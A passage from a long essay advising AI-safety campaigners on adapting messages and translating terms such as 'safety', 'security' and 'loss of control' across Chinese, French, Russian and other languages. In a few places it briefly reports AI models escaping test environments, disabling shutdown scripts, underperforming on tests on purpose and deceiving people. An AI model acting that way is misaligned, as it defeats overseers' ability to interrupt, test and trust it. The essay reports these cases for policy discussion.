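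The same forum post reports that concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years, and attributes the figures to Seismic. Trippenbach and colleagues, who include Seismic staff, describe that concern as steady at about 60% in various polls. Campaigners should find the source of the reported fall before citing it.

More recent American work suggests that an argument about extinction can work if it comes at the end of a message. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups held in July and August 2026, in which people turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. The story that worked with both conservatives and liberals, men and women, began with current problems such as jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children. It then described an OpenAI model that had escaped its closed test environment,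 hacked others and deceived people, and ended with catastrophe. Focus groups are small, and dial reactions are weak evidence of how people would vote. But the order makes sense, because listeners hear about a specific case before they hear the general argument about loss of control. A translator could keep the order and replace the examples with local ones.

### The case for saying it plainly

Nate Soares thinks advocates do more harm by hiding the extinction argument than by stating it. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025), he argues that listeners notice a speaker's embarrassment, and that if advocates treat the danger as a shameful belief, other people will too. He describes a dinner at which he had urged advocates to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest claim anyone made was that future AI might help Iran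 make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, and that this might start within three years.

Soares also thinks that modest proposals make a large claim look insincere. His example is SB 1047, a failed California bill that he summarizes as more or less requiring AI companies to file annual safety reports. He thinks politicians found it "fishy" that people who believed everyone might die were asking for paperwork, and treated the bill as ordinary regulation of an ordinary industry. A friend who helped draft the bill drew the opposite lesson, that a slightly weaker version might have passed. Soares accepts that the episode can't settle the disagreement.

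His best evidence is the reception of the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. They asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. This is impressive for such a blunt book, but most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment, and cold emails to celebrities got few replies. The endorsements show that some serious people respond well to the argument, but not that most people do.

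Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people before and after a talk and discussion about the book at Harvard. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Plain argument evidently didn't drive these people away, but an audience with a median estimate of 50% beforehand is hardly typical, and no follow-up tested whether the change lasted.

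Politicians may be a better audience for this argument than the general public, because they have time to question the speaker, while someone scrolling through a phone sees only one sentence. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* criticizes extinction messages, but it credits three staff at the campaign group ControlAI with using catastrophic risk to win the public support of more than a hundred British parliamentarians for AI safety measures. In Canada, the AI researcher David Krueger told a committee that some people in the industry want AI to replace humanity, according to the parliamentary record at openparliament.ca. He named computer chips as the place to intervene, since nobody can continue the race without huge numbers of them.

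Ordinary people don't necessarily reject the extinction argument either. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% agreed with a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 26% disagreed. The most common objection, given by 36% of those who disagreed, was that other problems were more important. This is more consistent with Seismic's finding that AI ranks low among people's concerns than with the theory that people recoil from thoughts of death.

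Critics also object that talk of extinction distracts people from harms already happening. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Reading about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about present harms. A later review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), points out that funders and regulators could neglect present harms even if readers don't.

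Much of the dispute disappears once a campaign decides what it is asking for. Only an extreme danger justifies a demand as extreme as a worldwide halt to superintelligence, so a campaign that asks for a halt but talks only about office jobs will sound odd. So will one that predicts extinction but asks only for an annual report. A law on testing chatbots for children needs no argument about extinction. Soares adds that by courage he means the content of a message, not its tone, so a Japanese version could be much more polite than the English and still satisfy him.

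### Who should speak

Seismic's test compared themes and styles but not speakers, who may matter as much. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research from the 1940s in which conversations with respected people in a community influenced voters more than the mass media did. *Messages, frames and messengers*, a forum post by a communications specialist from the climate movement, argues that AI safety has neglected such people. Climate Outreach, a British charity, divides the public into seven groups by their values, works out whom each group trusts, and trains those people to talk about climate change. The specialist found no organisation doing this for AI with doctors, clergy or other professionals, but asked readers to point out any they knew of.

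For about a decade, wealthy donors funded AI safety work aimed at universities, think tanks and governments. Some campaigners are now turning to people who make online videos. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the public knows little about the danger and gets much of its information from such creators. A creator's audience trusts that particular person, and translation alone won't reproduce that trust in another language. A Spanish-language campaign needs a Spanish-speaking creator, who will want to use their own words.

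Famous public figures suit a different audience. In March 2026 former presidents and prime ministers joined Nobel laureates and AI leaders in The Elders' declaration *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good*. The declaration acknowledges that AI could benefit healthcare, education and agriculture before discussing its harms, which should help in countries where people are hopeful about AI. But such speakers may put off people who feel that the powerful are imposing AI on them. "It's for those people up there, it's not for us," a former teacher in Lancashire said in *UK Compass*, a study of British opinion.

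Soares recommends reminding sceptics that Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies share the concern. Citing the company heads may not persuade some local audiences. In the five countries Seismic surveyed, 42% of people thought AI developers did not have the public's interests in mind, and 33% thought they did. In Sweden, only 23% thought developers' interests matched society's. People who distrust a company's motives may still believe its warnings, or they may take them for advertising. A translator can find out which by asking a few of them.

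A speaker also needs to know about the subject of the claim. A children's doctor can describe what chatbots do to lonely patients but has no special knowledge of superintelligence. A bishop or an imam can explain why human life should not depend on a machine's decisions, but should let someone else discuss whether the machine can escape. Local campaigns may therefore need a trusted person to introduce the subject and a researcher who speaks the local language to answer questions.

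### Local versions in practice

**China.** When Todd advised against rushing to translate effective altruism, he suggested that a Chinese text might quote Mozi where an English one would quote Peter Singer. He said Chinese writers use historical analogies and ancient quotations much more than English writers do. Mozi, a philosopher of around 400 BC, taught "universal concern" (兼愛), meaning concern for all people, so the moral claim would stay roughly the same. Todd reported no test of the suggestion.

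Mozi's doctrine of universal concern explains why readers should care about strangers, but not why a machine might be dangerous. The book named after him contains a story that is more useful for a warning about AI. When a king planned to attack a small neighbouring state with newly invented siege ladders, Mozi walked for ten days and nights to talk him out of it. A writer could use this story to introduce the idea that people can choose not to use an impressive invention.

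**Sweden.** The think tank Futurion repeated Seismic's survey with 2,013 Swedes in March 2026, an election year. Futurion's *Under ytan* ("Under the surface") presents AI as a matter of work, security and trust. Futurion asks whether the Swedish model, in which unions, employers and the state help workers through economic change, can cope with AI. It thought the Swedish debate had concentrated on innovation and competitiveness.

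The adaptation is skilful, but the survey does not show that Swedes fear job losses most. Mass unemployment worried 57% of them, while 72% worried about AI phone bots that defraud people, and the same share worried about sexualised deepfakes of children. Only 29% of workers expected AI to have a large effect on their own job. Three in five agreed that people would inevitably lose control of AI models smarter than themselves, and 44% wanted to stop the pursuit of AGI. A Swedish campaigner could therefore speak quite openly about losing control of AI. The survey did not measure the report's effect on public opinion.

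**The United Kingdom.** On 28 February 2026 a coalition of campaign groups marched in London, focusing on the offices of companies such as OpenAI and Meta. Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026) lists PauseAI next to Pull the Plug, which wants ordinary people to have a say in how AI affects their lives. The marchers' argument was about power and democracy as much as survival. MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026) reports that the coalition demanded binding citizens' assemblies and a global pause on research into the most advanced AI. The forum post on extinction messages says around 300 people attended PauseAI's February protest, apparently this march, making it the group's largest so far. By comparison, a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures and stopped the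 project.

**Australia and the summit in India.** Before the AI summit in India in February 2026, PauseAI ran petitions asking governments to take safety seriously there. PauseAI Australia's version focused on Australia's role and introduced two local organisers, Michael from the Melbourne protest and Peter, who founded the Canberra group. It acknowledged AI's contribution to productivity and medicine before describing the risks, and collected 6,796 signatures. A petition for several countries had reached only 1,000 a few days before the summit, according to PauseAI Global's *1.000+ signatures and counting! Help increase momentum for the final week!* (2026). That petition came with a tool that drafted an email to policymakers in the reader's own country. The Australian petition did better, but perhaps only because it was better publicised. Neither is much evidence of how to persuade Indians,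 since both used the summit to press governments outside India.

**The United States.** *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* puts family, friendship and faith communities alongside safety tests for chatbots. This gives religious and conservative readers a reason to care that doesn't depend on any view about superintelligence. In August 2026 campaigners presented the same declaration in a petition titled *Protect people, not Big Tech's profits* (2026), which sounds much more left-wing. The petition changed the opening but kept the demands, so a suspicious reader could compare the two versions. Testing whether either opening helped would require comparing their effects, because the number of signatures would only show how popular the petition was.

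### What adapting can cost

A successful message can win support for the wrong policy. Futurion asked Swedes which measures they wanted from the state, and the measures they wanted differ in how they would affect the danger of losing control of AI.

| Measure | Support in Sweden | Would it make loss of control less likely? |
|---|---|---|
| Make AI companies liable for damage | 50% | Somewhat, by discouraging carelessness |
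| Require an emergency off switch | 47% | Only if the system can't get round it |
| Independent tests of large models before release | 37% | Yes, if testers look for dangerous abilities |
| State licences for training large models | 37% | Yes, if the state can refuse them |
| Help for workers to stay employed | 34% | No |
| Higher benefits for people who lose jobs to AI | 32% | No |
| Controls on sales of advanced chips | 25% | Probably, by limiting who can build such systems |

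A campaign about jobs will attract people who want retraining and better benefits. Both are reasonable demands, but a country could meet them and still do nothing about superintelligence. Krueger considers chip controls a key point of intervention, but they are the least popular measure on the list, and a message about jobs gives people no reason to ask for them.

Seismic answers that small laws can become the basis for broader regulation. Anger about chatbots and teenage suicide could produce independent audits, tests before release and protection for whistleblowers, which regulators could later use against larger dangers. Trippenbach and colleagues warn that politicians might instead stop at parental controls and age limits, which would calm the public without giving regulators any new abilities. The Pro-Human declaration illustrates the difficulty. It calls for tests of whether a chatbot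 increases suicidal thoughts, but a laboratory set up to run those tests would need quite different experts to find out whether a model can escape its controls.

There are some encouraging precedents. Britain's Online Safety Act owed much to the death of one teenager, Molly Russell, and Parliament has since extended it to AI chatbots. The law has grown a good deal, but so far to cover other harms to users and not loss of control. In 2025 California passed a law on companion chatbots in the same session as SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The child-safety campaign may have helped SB 53 pass, or the timing may have been a coincidence.

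People who join a campaign to protect their jobs may later leave it for the same reason. A real halt to AI development would reduce investment and could cause a recession. That would be a good reason for these supporters to oppose the halt, but not for those who joined because they feared extinction. A campaign that expects to ask for a halt later should therefore explain the risk of extinction early, while it still has its supporters' attention.

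Telling different audiences different things can also reduce trust. An encyclopedia article on the American group *Alliance for Secure AI* describes a six-figure advertising campaign in June 2025 that gave different political audiences different messages. This is common in advertising, and harmless if the messages are compatible. But an international movement runs a greater risk of exposure than it used to, because anyone can now machine-translate a Polish leaflet and compare it with the English one. If the Polish version mentions only jobs and the English version predicts that everyone on Earth will die, an opponent will say that the campaign is hiding its real aim, and Polish readers may agree.

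### Where adaptation becomes distortion

Campaigners can check their versions by imagining each audience reading the other's. If Polish readers saw the English leaflet, would they feel that the campaign had chosen the part most relevant to them, or that it had tricked them into signing?

A translation normally passes this check if it changes only the order, examples, tone or speaker, or focuses on one true harm out of several. It fails if it changes how likely a harm is. Yudkowsky and Soares write that superintelligence built with current methods *would* kill everyone, and a translator who changes this to "could" has published a different claim under their names. A translation that makes a cautious scientific report more frightening has the same problem. A translator who finds the original too strong or too weak can ask the author for permission to change it, or write a new text under their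 own name.

Citing a respected figure to support a message needs the same care. It is fair to quote Mozi on universal concern, but claiming that he would have opposed superintelligence attributes to him an opinion he never expressed and can't dispute.

Leaving out extinction is the hardest case to judge, because every leaflet leaves out nearly everything. Whether the omission is deceptive depends on what the reader is agreeing to. A parent who signs a petition for safety tests on children's chatbots has been told the reason for it, even if the organisers also fear something worse. But if the organisers then put that parent's name on a demand to halt all work on superintelligence, the parent has not been told the reason for that demand. Campaigners also have to believe the argument they use. A group that privately thinks job losses are trivial, and talks about them only because they test well,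 is deceiving people even if every figure in its leaflet is correct.

A local group can prevent most of this by publishing a page in its own language that states its main concern and everything it is asking for, and by printing the page's address on every leaflet. If the group would be embarrassed for leaflet readers to see that page, it should rewrite the leaflet.

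## Words for safety, security and control

In English, "AI safety" is about preventing harm in general and "AI security" is about stopping attackers. Chinese has one ordinary word for both, *anquan* (安全), so a Chinese reader who sees "AI *anquan*" may think of an AI system that escapes its makers' control, a hacker who steals data or a chatbot that criticises the Communist Party.

### How Chinese readers tell the meanings apart

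The noun before *anquan* usually shows which meaning is intended. 食品安全 is food safety, meaning food that won't make people ill, while 粮食安全 ("grain *anquan*") is food security, meaning enough to eat. 网络安全 is cybersecurity and 国家安全 is national security. The meaning is less clear after "artificial intelligence", because AI can cause accidents, be attacked and produce text that the government bans.

The surrounding text may narrow down the meaning. In July 2024 the Communist Party's leaders called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence", in the official English. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, Sheehan (2024) inferred from the nearby items that the leaders probably meant large-scale threats to the public, though it was unclear which ones. The clause came after food and drug safety,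 in a passage on disasters and public safety, and the leaders dealt with AI-generated content in a separate section. In the same passage, the official translators translated the Chinese term 生物安全 as "biosafety and biosecurity".

Translators disagree when the context is mixed. The translator of the *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)* for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, chose "security" for most of the text and explained why in a note. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *First White Paper on AI Agent Security Governance* (2025) announces a paper that appears to be the one a Tsinghua University glossary calls "AI Agent Safety Governance". The law firm Morrison Foerster lists one Chinese document under a heading with "Security" and calls it a "Safety" framework in the next sentence. People searching in English for Chinese work on AI safety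 will miss much of it unless they also search for "AI security".

### Development and *anquan*

Chinese officials often pair *anquan* with development. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said in September 2026 that Beijing gives equal weight to AI development and security. "Security" is the better translation here, because the pairing belongs to national policy in general. Sheehan quotes a long-standing party slogan that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security, which would hardly make sense with "safety" instead.

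Pairing development with safety/security can signal looser rules. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, note that the final version of China's 2023 rules on generative AI called for equal emphasis on both, while the earlier draft was more restrictive. A campaigner who asks Chinese readers to put safety before development therefore contradicts a familiar official phrase and will probably have to justify doing so.

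The order of "safety" and "development" can change with the audience. In February 2025, a group of Chinese institutions launched a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Its English name is the China AI Safety and Development Association, but its Chinese name translates as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* Singer and colleagues suggest that the English order stresses safety to foreigners, while the Chinese order keeps development first for a domestic audience.

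The two versions of the group's launch document, which Singer and colleagues reprint, support this. In the English version, countries are willing to cooperate on "AI safety and governance", while in the Chinese version they are willing to cooperate on AI *development* and safety governance (人工智能发展和安全治理). The English also proposes early warning "thresholds" for AI systems that might threaten humanity's existence, while the Chinese proposes only early warning. Thresholds are a firmer commitment because someone has to set them.

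### One sentence in three versions

China's AI Safety Governance Framework is the clearest example of translators choosing between "safety" and "security" for the Chinese word *anquan*. A standards committee, TC260, publishes the non-binding framework under the guidance of the country's internet regulator and has released a new version every September since 2024. TC260's full English name is National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, so *anquan* is translated as "security" in the committee's name and "safety" in the framework's.

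The committee opens its list of principles with a very long sentence that contains *anquan* five times. The Chinese in the table is from TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). The official English is from the 2024 version, which has the same five phrases. An American archive reproduces that version as AGORA's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)* (2024). The other English versions are from China Daily (2024), a state newspaper that evidently made its own translation, and from Singer and colleagues' translation of the same formula in another document.

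| Chinese | Official English | Another English version | What the choice suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 可持续的安全观 | "sustainable security" | | Relations between countries |
| 发展和安全并重 | "equal emphasis on development and security" | "safety/security" (Singer and colleagues) | Growth weighed against threats to the state, or against any danger |
| 人工智能安全风险 | "AI safety risks" | "AI security" (China Daily) | Accidents and misuse, or attacks |
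| 安全责任 | "responsibilities for AI safety" | | Duties like those of a factory or mine owner |
| 安全、可靠、公平、透明 | "safe, reliable, equitable, and transparent" | "secure, reliable, fair and transparent" (China Daily) | A product that does no harm, or one that resists intruders |

The official translators used "security" for the first two phrases and "safety" or "safe" for the other three. An English reader would conclude that the committee was discussing two subjects, national policy and the behaviour of machines. The Chinese sentence does not separate them in this way. China Daily's version reads like a plan for cyber defence. None of these translations is wrong, but a campaigner who quoted only the official one could make the committee sound closer to Western AI safety groups than it is.

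The sentence itself has also changed. The 2024 English includes a promise to safeguard "national sovereignty, security and development interests", which is absent from the 2026 Chinese. The committee has added a promise to study shared rules for catastrophic AI risks. Under the next heading, the 2024 English lists risks to national security, the public interest and individual rights, and the 2026 Chinese adds risks to human survival and development (人类生存发展). These changes are better evidence of official thinking than the choice between "safety" and "security", and a translator who worked from the old English would miss them.

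### Accident prevention or content control?

The 2026 framework contains plenty of material on accident prevention. TC260 describes models that rewrote or disabled the script meant to shut them down, deliberately did worse in tests, or broke out of isolation and entered real outside systems. It treats these behaviors as challenges to people's ability to interrupt AI and test it properly.

In the previous item on the same list, the committee warns that attackers may trick a model into producing "illegal information" (违法信息), which in China includes much political speech. The 2024 version was more open. Under the heading "Risks of information and content safety", it warned of threats to national security and "ideological security". "Content safety" makes an English speaker think of parental filters. Singer and colleagues call the same concern "content security" and explain that it means protecting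 the party's tightly managed information environment.

TC260 also lists foreign export controls on chips as a safety risk, because they could cut off China's supply. Some Western campaigners want controls on chip sales to make AI safer. When discussing "AI safety", a Chinese official could therefore describe chip controls as a risk, while a Canadian researcher could describe them as a way to reduce risk.

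Analysts have read Chinese policy in two ways. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found growing concern about loss of control in the second version of the framework. A new appendix put human control at the top of its principles, and TC260 suggested "circuit breakers" and one-click controls for extreme situations. Sheehan and Singer also thought the framework was mainly for Chinese readers, since TC260 launched it at a domestic cybersecurity event and has used it to plan national standards. If they are right, the passages on loss of control were not written only for diplomatic purposes.

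Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, warned in 2025 that the shared word hides a difference. He examined generative AI standards that took effect that November, which require developers to test their models with a bank of at least 2,000 questions and to update the question bank at least once a month. The standards list 31 "main safety and security risks", starting with violations of "core socialist values". A set of sample questions, written partly by a body that helped draft the standards, treats advocating human rights as a possible threat to state power.

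Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Two praised the government's efforts without naming any programmes, and the third suggested some programmes along with government initiatives. The test covered only three chatbots and a few questions, but the answers are what one would expect from the standards.

The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because Colville describes what companies have to do before they can release a model, while Sheehan and Singer describe what officials and their advisers discuss. The Carnegie researchers accept that control of political content has driven China's binding rules and think this is unlikely to change. CSET (2025) summarised several of the standards and likewise found that they mainly reflect worry about content the party finds objectionable, although they also cover bias, privacy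 and copyright. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest, 2024) gives an example of how other concerns can be left out. A technical document on testing generative AI included an instruction for companies to consider long-term risks such as deception, but the first draft of the more authoritative national standard based on it omitted those risks.

Evidence from 2026 somewhat strengthens Carnegie's position. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that a policy Chinese regulators issued in May names "operational loss of control" as a risk from AI agents, and that China has begun drafting a mandatory standard for these agents. The older meanings persist, however. In September the minister of state security called for stronger AI security because American models might threaten China's infrastructure. Within two weeks of that call, another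 official warned about models that escape their test environments.

This affects translation in both directions. The statement that China has strict AI safety rules is true, but people who read it in an English article will probably picture the wrong rules. A Chinese leaflet that asks the government to strengthen AI *anquan* without further explanation could sound like a request for more censorship.

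### Is English unusual?

German, Spanish, Russian, Italian, Portuguese and Polish each have one everyday word for both safety and security, but French, Japanese and Korean have more than one. Specialists separate the two ideas in all of these languages when they need to. *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (Center for AI Policy, 2025) is therefore partly right in claiming that "English is one of the few languages that differentiates between safety and security".

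| Language | Main words | How specialists separate the ideas | An official name |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | *sécurité*, *sûreté* | The roles differ between industries | Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle |
| German | *Sicherheit* | *Flugsicherheit* is flight safety; *Luftsicherheit* is protection against hijackers | Institut für KI-Sicherheit |
| Spanish | *seguridad* | Nuclear safety is *seguridad nuclear*; nuclear security adds *física* | Agencia Española de Supervisión de la Inteligencia Artificial |
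| Russian | *bezopasnost* (безопасность) | *Bezopasnost poletov* is flight safety; *aviatsionnaya bezopasnost* is aviation security | Research Center for Trusted Artificial Intelligence (translated) |
| Japanese | *anzen* (安全), *sekyuriti*, *anzen hoshō* (安全保障) | General safety, computer security and national security have separate words | AIセーフティ・インスティテュート ("AI Safety Institute" in Japanese letters) |
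| Korean | *anjeon* (안전), *boan* (보안), *anbo* (안보) | The same three-way division | AI안전연구소 (AI Safety Institute) |

French is the most confusing case because it has both words, but their meanings change between industries. At an airport, *sécurité* means preventing crashes and *sûreté* means stopping terrorists. At a nuclear power station, *sûreté* means preventing accidents, while *sécurité* in French law is a broader term that also covers radiation protection and malicious acts. Translating "AI safety" as *sûreté de l'IA* would therefore suggest accident prevention to nuclear engineers but protection against attacks to airport staff.

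French institutions have settled on *sécurité*. Canada's AI Safety Institute is called the Institut canadien de la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle in French. A translator gains little by using *sûreté* instead, since it would make a text harder to find and still need an explanation. Readers can't tell from the official name which dangers an institute studies, though. Singer and colleagues note that when France announced its institute in January 2025, it did not discuss the possibility that advanced AI might be hard to keep under control.

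The German aerospace centre's Institut für KI-Sicherheit calls itself the Institute for AI Safety and Security in English, using two words to translate *Sicherheit*. The Spanish and Russian bodies in the table avoid the problem by using "supervision" and "trusted" in their names instead of a word for safety or security. The Russian word *bezopasnost* also appears in the name of the FSB, the security service, so a campaign for it may suggest the police to readers who already distrust them.

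A Russian-language report in the Azerbaijani newspaper Zerkalo uses the same root for cybersecurity, security logs and the safe operation of autonomous AI. It gives the name of China's framework in English, without a translation. This avoids a wrong translation, but readers who don't know English have to guess what the framework is about.

In an article on the same framework, the Korean news site OhmyNews needed three words to translate *anquan*: *anjeon* in the framework's title, *boan* for cybersecurity and *anbo* for the ideological security that illegal information might threaten. Korean readers can therefore see a distinction that Chinese readers must infer from context, but the Korean writer had to decide each time which meaning the Chinese committee intended.

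Chinese can be just as precise. Weng Chunlu, a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains Communist Party officials, uses an AI "Chernobyl accident" as the central image of a 2025 paper on safety design. A reader who has Chernobyl in mind will not take *anquan* to mean censorship or hacking. The ambiguity is therefore mostly a problem in names and slogans, which are too short to include an example.

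### When an institute changes its name

In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, reported that the institute would concentrate on harms with a clear perpetrator, such as cyberattacks, fraud and biological weapons, and would not cover bias or freedom of speech. The group objected that this was like worrying about who is flying an aeroplane but not whether the aeroplane works.

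English speakers could argue about the British AI Safety Institute becoming the AI Security Institute because English has separate words for safety and security. In French, German, Spanish or Russian, the obvious translations of the two names are the same. Elmgren and Guest searched Chinese sources for two possible translations of "AI Safety Institute", 人工智能安全研究所 and 人工智能安全研究院, which differ only in the word for "institute". Either would translate the new name equally well, so a literal Chinese headline about the change could give the same name for both.

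A Japanese translator can show the change from "safety" to "security" in the institute's name by replacing *anzen* with *sekyuriti*. A Korean translator has to choose between *boan*, which suggests computers, and *anbo*, which suggests the armed forces. The abbreviation doesn't show the change, because it is still AISI.

Translators also shouldn't judge the institute's work by its name alone. The Standard reports that a Chinese model, Kimi K3, got round the restrictions of one of the institute's test environments in August 2026. Testing whether a model stays within its limits is safety work in the sense most campaigners use, whatever the institute is called. A translator should give the English name once and add a short explanation, for example that the institute changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name in 2025 to stress crime and national security, and still tests whether models stay within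 their limits.

In June 2025 the United States renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. This change is easier to translate because it removes the word "safety" in every language. According to Singer and colleagues, the renamed institute kept many of its core functions.

Names can also fit better in translation than in the original. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together Chinese and Western scientists, and their Chinese name uses *anquan*. Their April 2026 meeting in London was about AI-driven attacks, as Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reports. The Chinese name suits that topic better because *anquan* covers security as well as safety.

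### Losing control

The usual Chinese term for loss of control is *shikong* (失控), an everyday word that also describes a skidding car or an unruly crowd. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a centre at Tsinghua University, found no established definition of the term for AI in Chinese writing. It therefore proposes that loss of control occurs when either a system fails to work towards the goals people intended or people cannot effectively supervise it and intervene.

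Only the second half matches what English-speaking campaigners usually mean by "loss of control". The first half could describe a delivery robot that takes a wrong turn. A Chinese report of *shikong* may therefore concern a fault that an engineer corrected in a minute, so the translator needs to check which sense is meant before using the English phrase.

The glossary also suggests applying two tests from international law to AI. Courts use them to decide whether a government is responsible for an armed group. A government has "overall control" if it pays for or equips the group and helps plan its operations. It has "effective control" of a particular act only if someone can prove that it gave the order. By this analogy, a company that builds an agent and sets its task has overall control, but may lack effective control over a step the agent chose for itself. English campaigners rarely make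 this distinction, though it would help explain how people can be in charge of a system and still unable to answer for what it does.

Some official uses of *shikong* refer to risks other than AI escaping. In the second version of China's framework, TC260 warned of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, meaning that terrorists might learn from a chatbot how to build them. A count of "loss of control" mentions intended to measure Chinese concern about rogue AI should exclude these uses.

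The official English can also be weaker than the Chinese. The same version includes a promise to guard against 威胁人类生存发展的失控风险, which means risks of loss of control that threaten humanity's survival and development. The official translators wrote "uncontrolled risks", which means risks that nobody has managed, such as a fire hazard in an office. The English therefore loses the idea that the AI itself might be out of control.

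Another Chinese phrase is *tuoli kongzhi* (脱离控制), to break away from control. It suggests an AI that leaves, while *shikong* describes a state of disorder and doesn't necessarily imply that anyone is to blame. The framework's translators also rendered *tuoli kongzhi* as "loss of human control". The phrase suits a campaigner who wants to describe a machine acting against its operators. A campaigner who wants to describe people gradually giving up decisions should probably avoid both terms and describe the process in a full sentence.

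### "Controllable" by whom?

*Kekong* (可控), "controllable", is harder to translate than it looks because it doesn't specify who is in control. Chinese leaders have promised for years to keep AI "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". Sheehan thinks that in the past they mostly meant national security and China's sovereign control over the technology. A chip made in China could be controllable in this sense even if people couldn't control the AI running on it.

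The petition *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for scientific consensus that superintelligence will be safe and controllable before anyone builds it. The obvious Chinese translation of "safe and controllable" is *anquan kekong* (安全可控), a stock official phrase. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) uses it to describe the guiding principles of the new framework. Chinese readers might think the petition demands something their government already promises. A translator can prevent this by writing that people must be able to correct the system and switch it off.

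The word "control" is also hard to translate. French *contrôle* and Russian *kontrol* (контроль) often mean checking or inspection, as when a conductor checks tickets, so "under human control" may sound as if somebody looks at the AI's work from time to time. French *maîtrise* and Russian *upravlenie* (управление) are closer to steering. Japanese writers choose between *seigyo* (制御), which engineers use for machines, and *shihai* (支配), which means domination and would make human control of AI sound oppressive.

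The talks between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026 show that a shared word may settle little. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

A committee of China's science ministry used the Chinese phrase in 2021, and Xi included it in his Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, so its appearance after the talks is weak evidence of a new concession. The phrase describes a result but doesn't specify who must do what to achieve it.

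"Guardrails" sounds more practical, because guardrails are things people build, but the word has a history in Chinese too. In 2023 Qin Gang, then foreign minister, complained that American talk of guardrails meant China should not respond when attacked. Chinese engineers use *anquan hulan* (安全护栏, "safety guardrails") more narrowly, and the CISS glossary defines it as measures that filter a model's inputs and outputs. A literal translation of Trump's phrase could therefore remind a diplomat of Qin's complaint and an engineer of these filters.

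The two accounts are compatible, but neither man is known to have accepted the other's wording. A translator should keep them separate and attribute each to its speaker. Merging them into "Both leaders agreed to keep AI under human control" would credit Trump with a statement that only the Chinese side reported.

### The translator's choices

The simplest choice is to use the ordinary local word and define it immediately. A Chinese translator would write *anquan* and add a sentence on which harms it covers. This keeps the text close to official language, which makes the text easier to find and probably less risky to publish in China. Readers who skip the definition will interpret the word in their own way, and back-translation won't reveal the problem, because the back-translator will correctly translate *anquan* as "safety".

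A qualifier makes the term more exact. In Chinese, *fangfan shikong* (防范失控, "preventing loss of control") is already in an official heading of the 2026 framework, so a cautious publisher is unlikely to object to it. But the phrase is too narrow for a report that also covers fraud or biological weapons, and it is unclear what counts as *shikong*.

Borrowing the English word, as Japan's institute did, avoids the old associations. German engineers do the same with "Safety" and "Security". But the borrowed word means little to people outside the field, and it makes the danger seem like a foreign concern. That may not matter in a technical paper, but it would be a serious problem in a leaflet for pensioners.

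Someone translating from a language with one word for both can write "safety/security", as Sheehan does for uncertain cases. This preserves the ambiguity and suits policy analysis, but it is ugly and hard to say aloud. "Safety and security" reads better but may add a meaning that the original lacked. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed a pledge that used the phrase "AI safety and security" in its English version. Readers abroad mostly saw it as a promise about catastrophic risks, while Colville thinks the signatories had political content at least as much in mind.

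Slogans and leaflets usually work better when they name the harm instead of using the label. "Don't build AI that nobody can switch off" is easier to translate than "Support AI safety", and it can't sound like a call for censorship or more police. But it leaves out every other danger, and readers who search for the phrase won't find the institutes and reports that use the official term. A group can solve this by printing the official term once, in smaller type, next to the address of a page that explains it.

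## Words for alignment and existential risk

"Safety" is hard to translate because it is an everyday word with several meanings. "Alignment" is hard because few English speakers outside the field know what it means in AI, so a translator has to choose a word for an idea that most readers have never come across.

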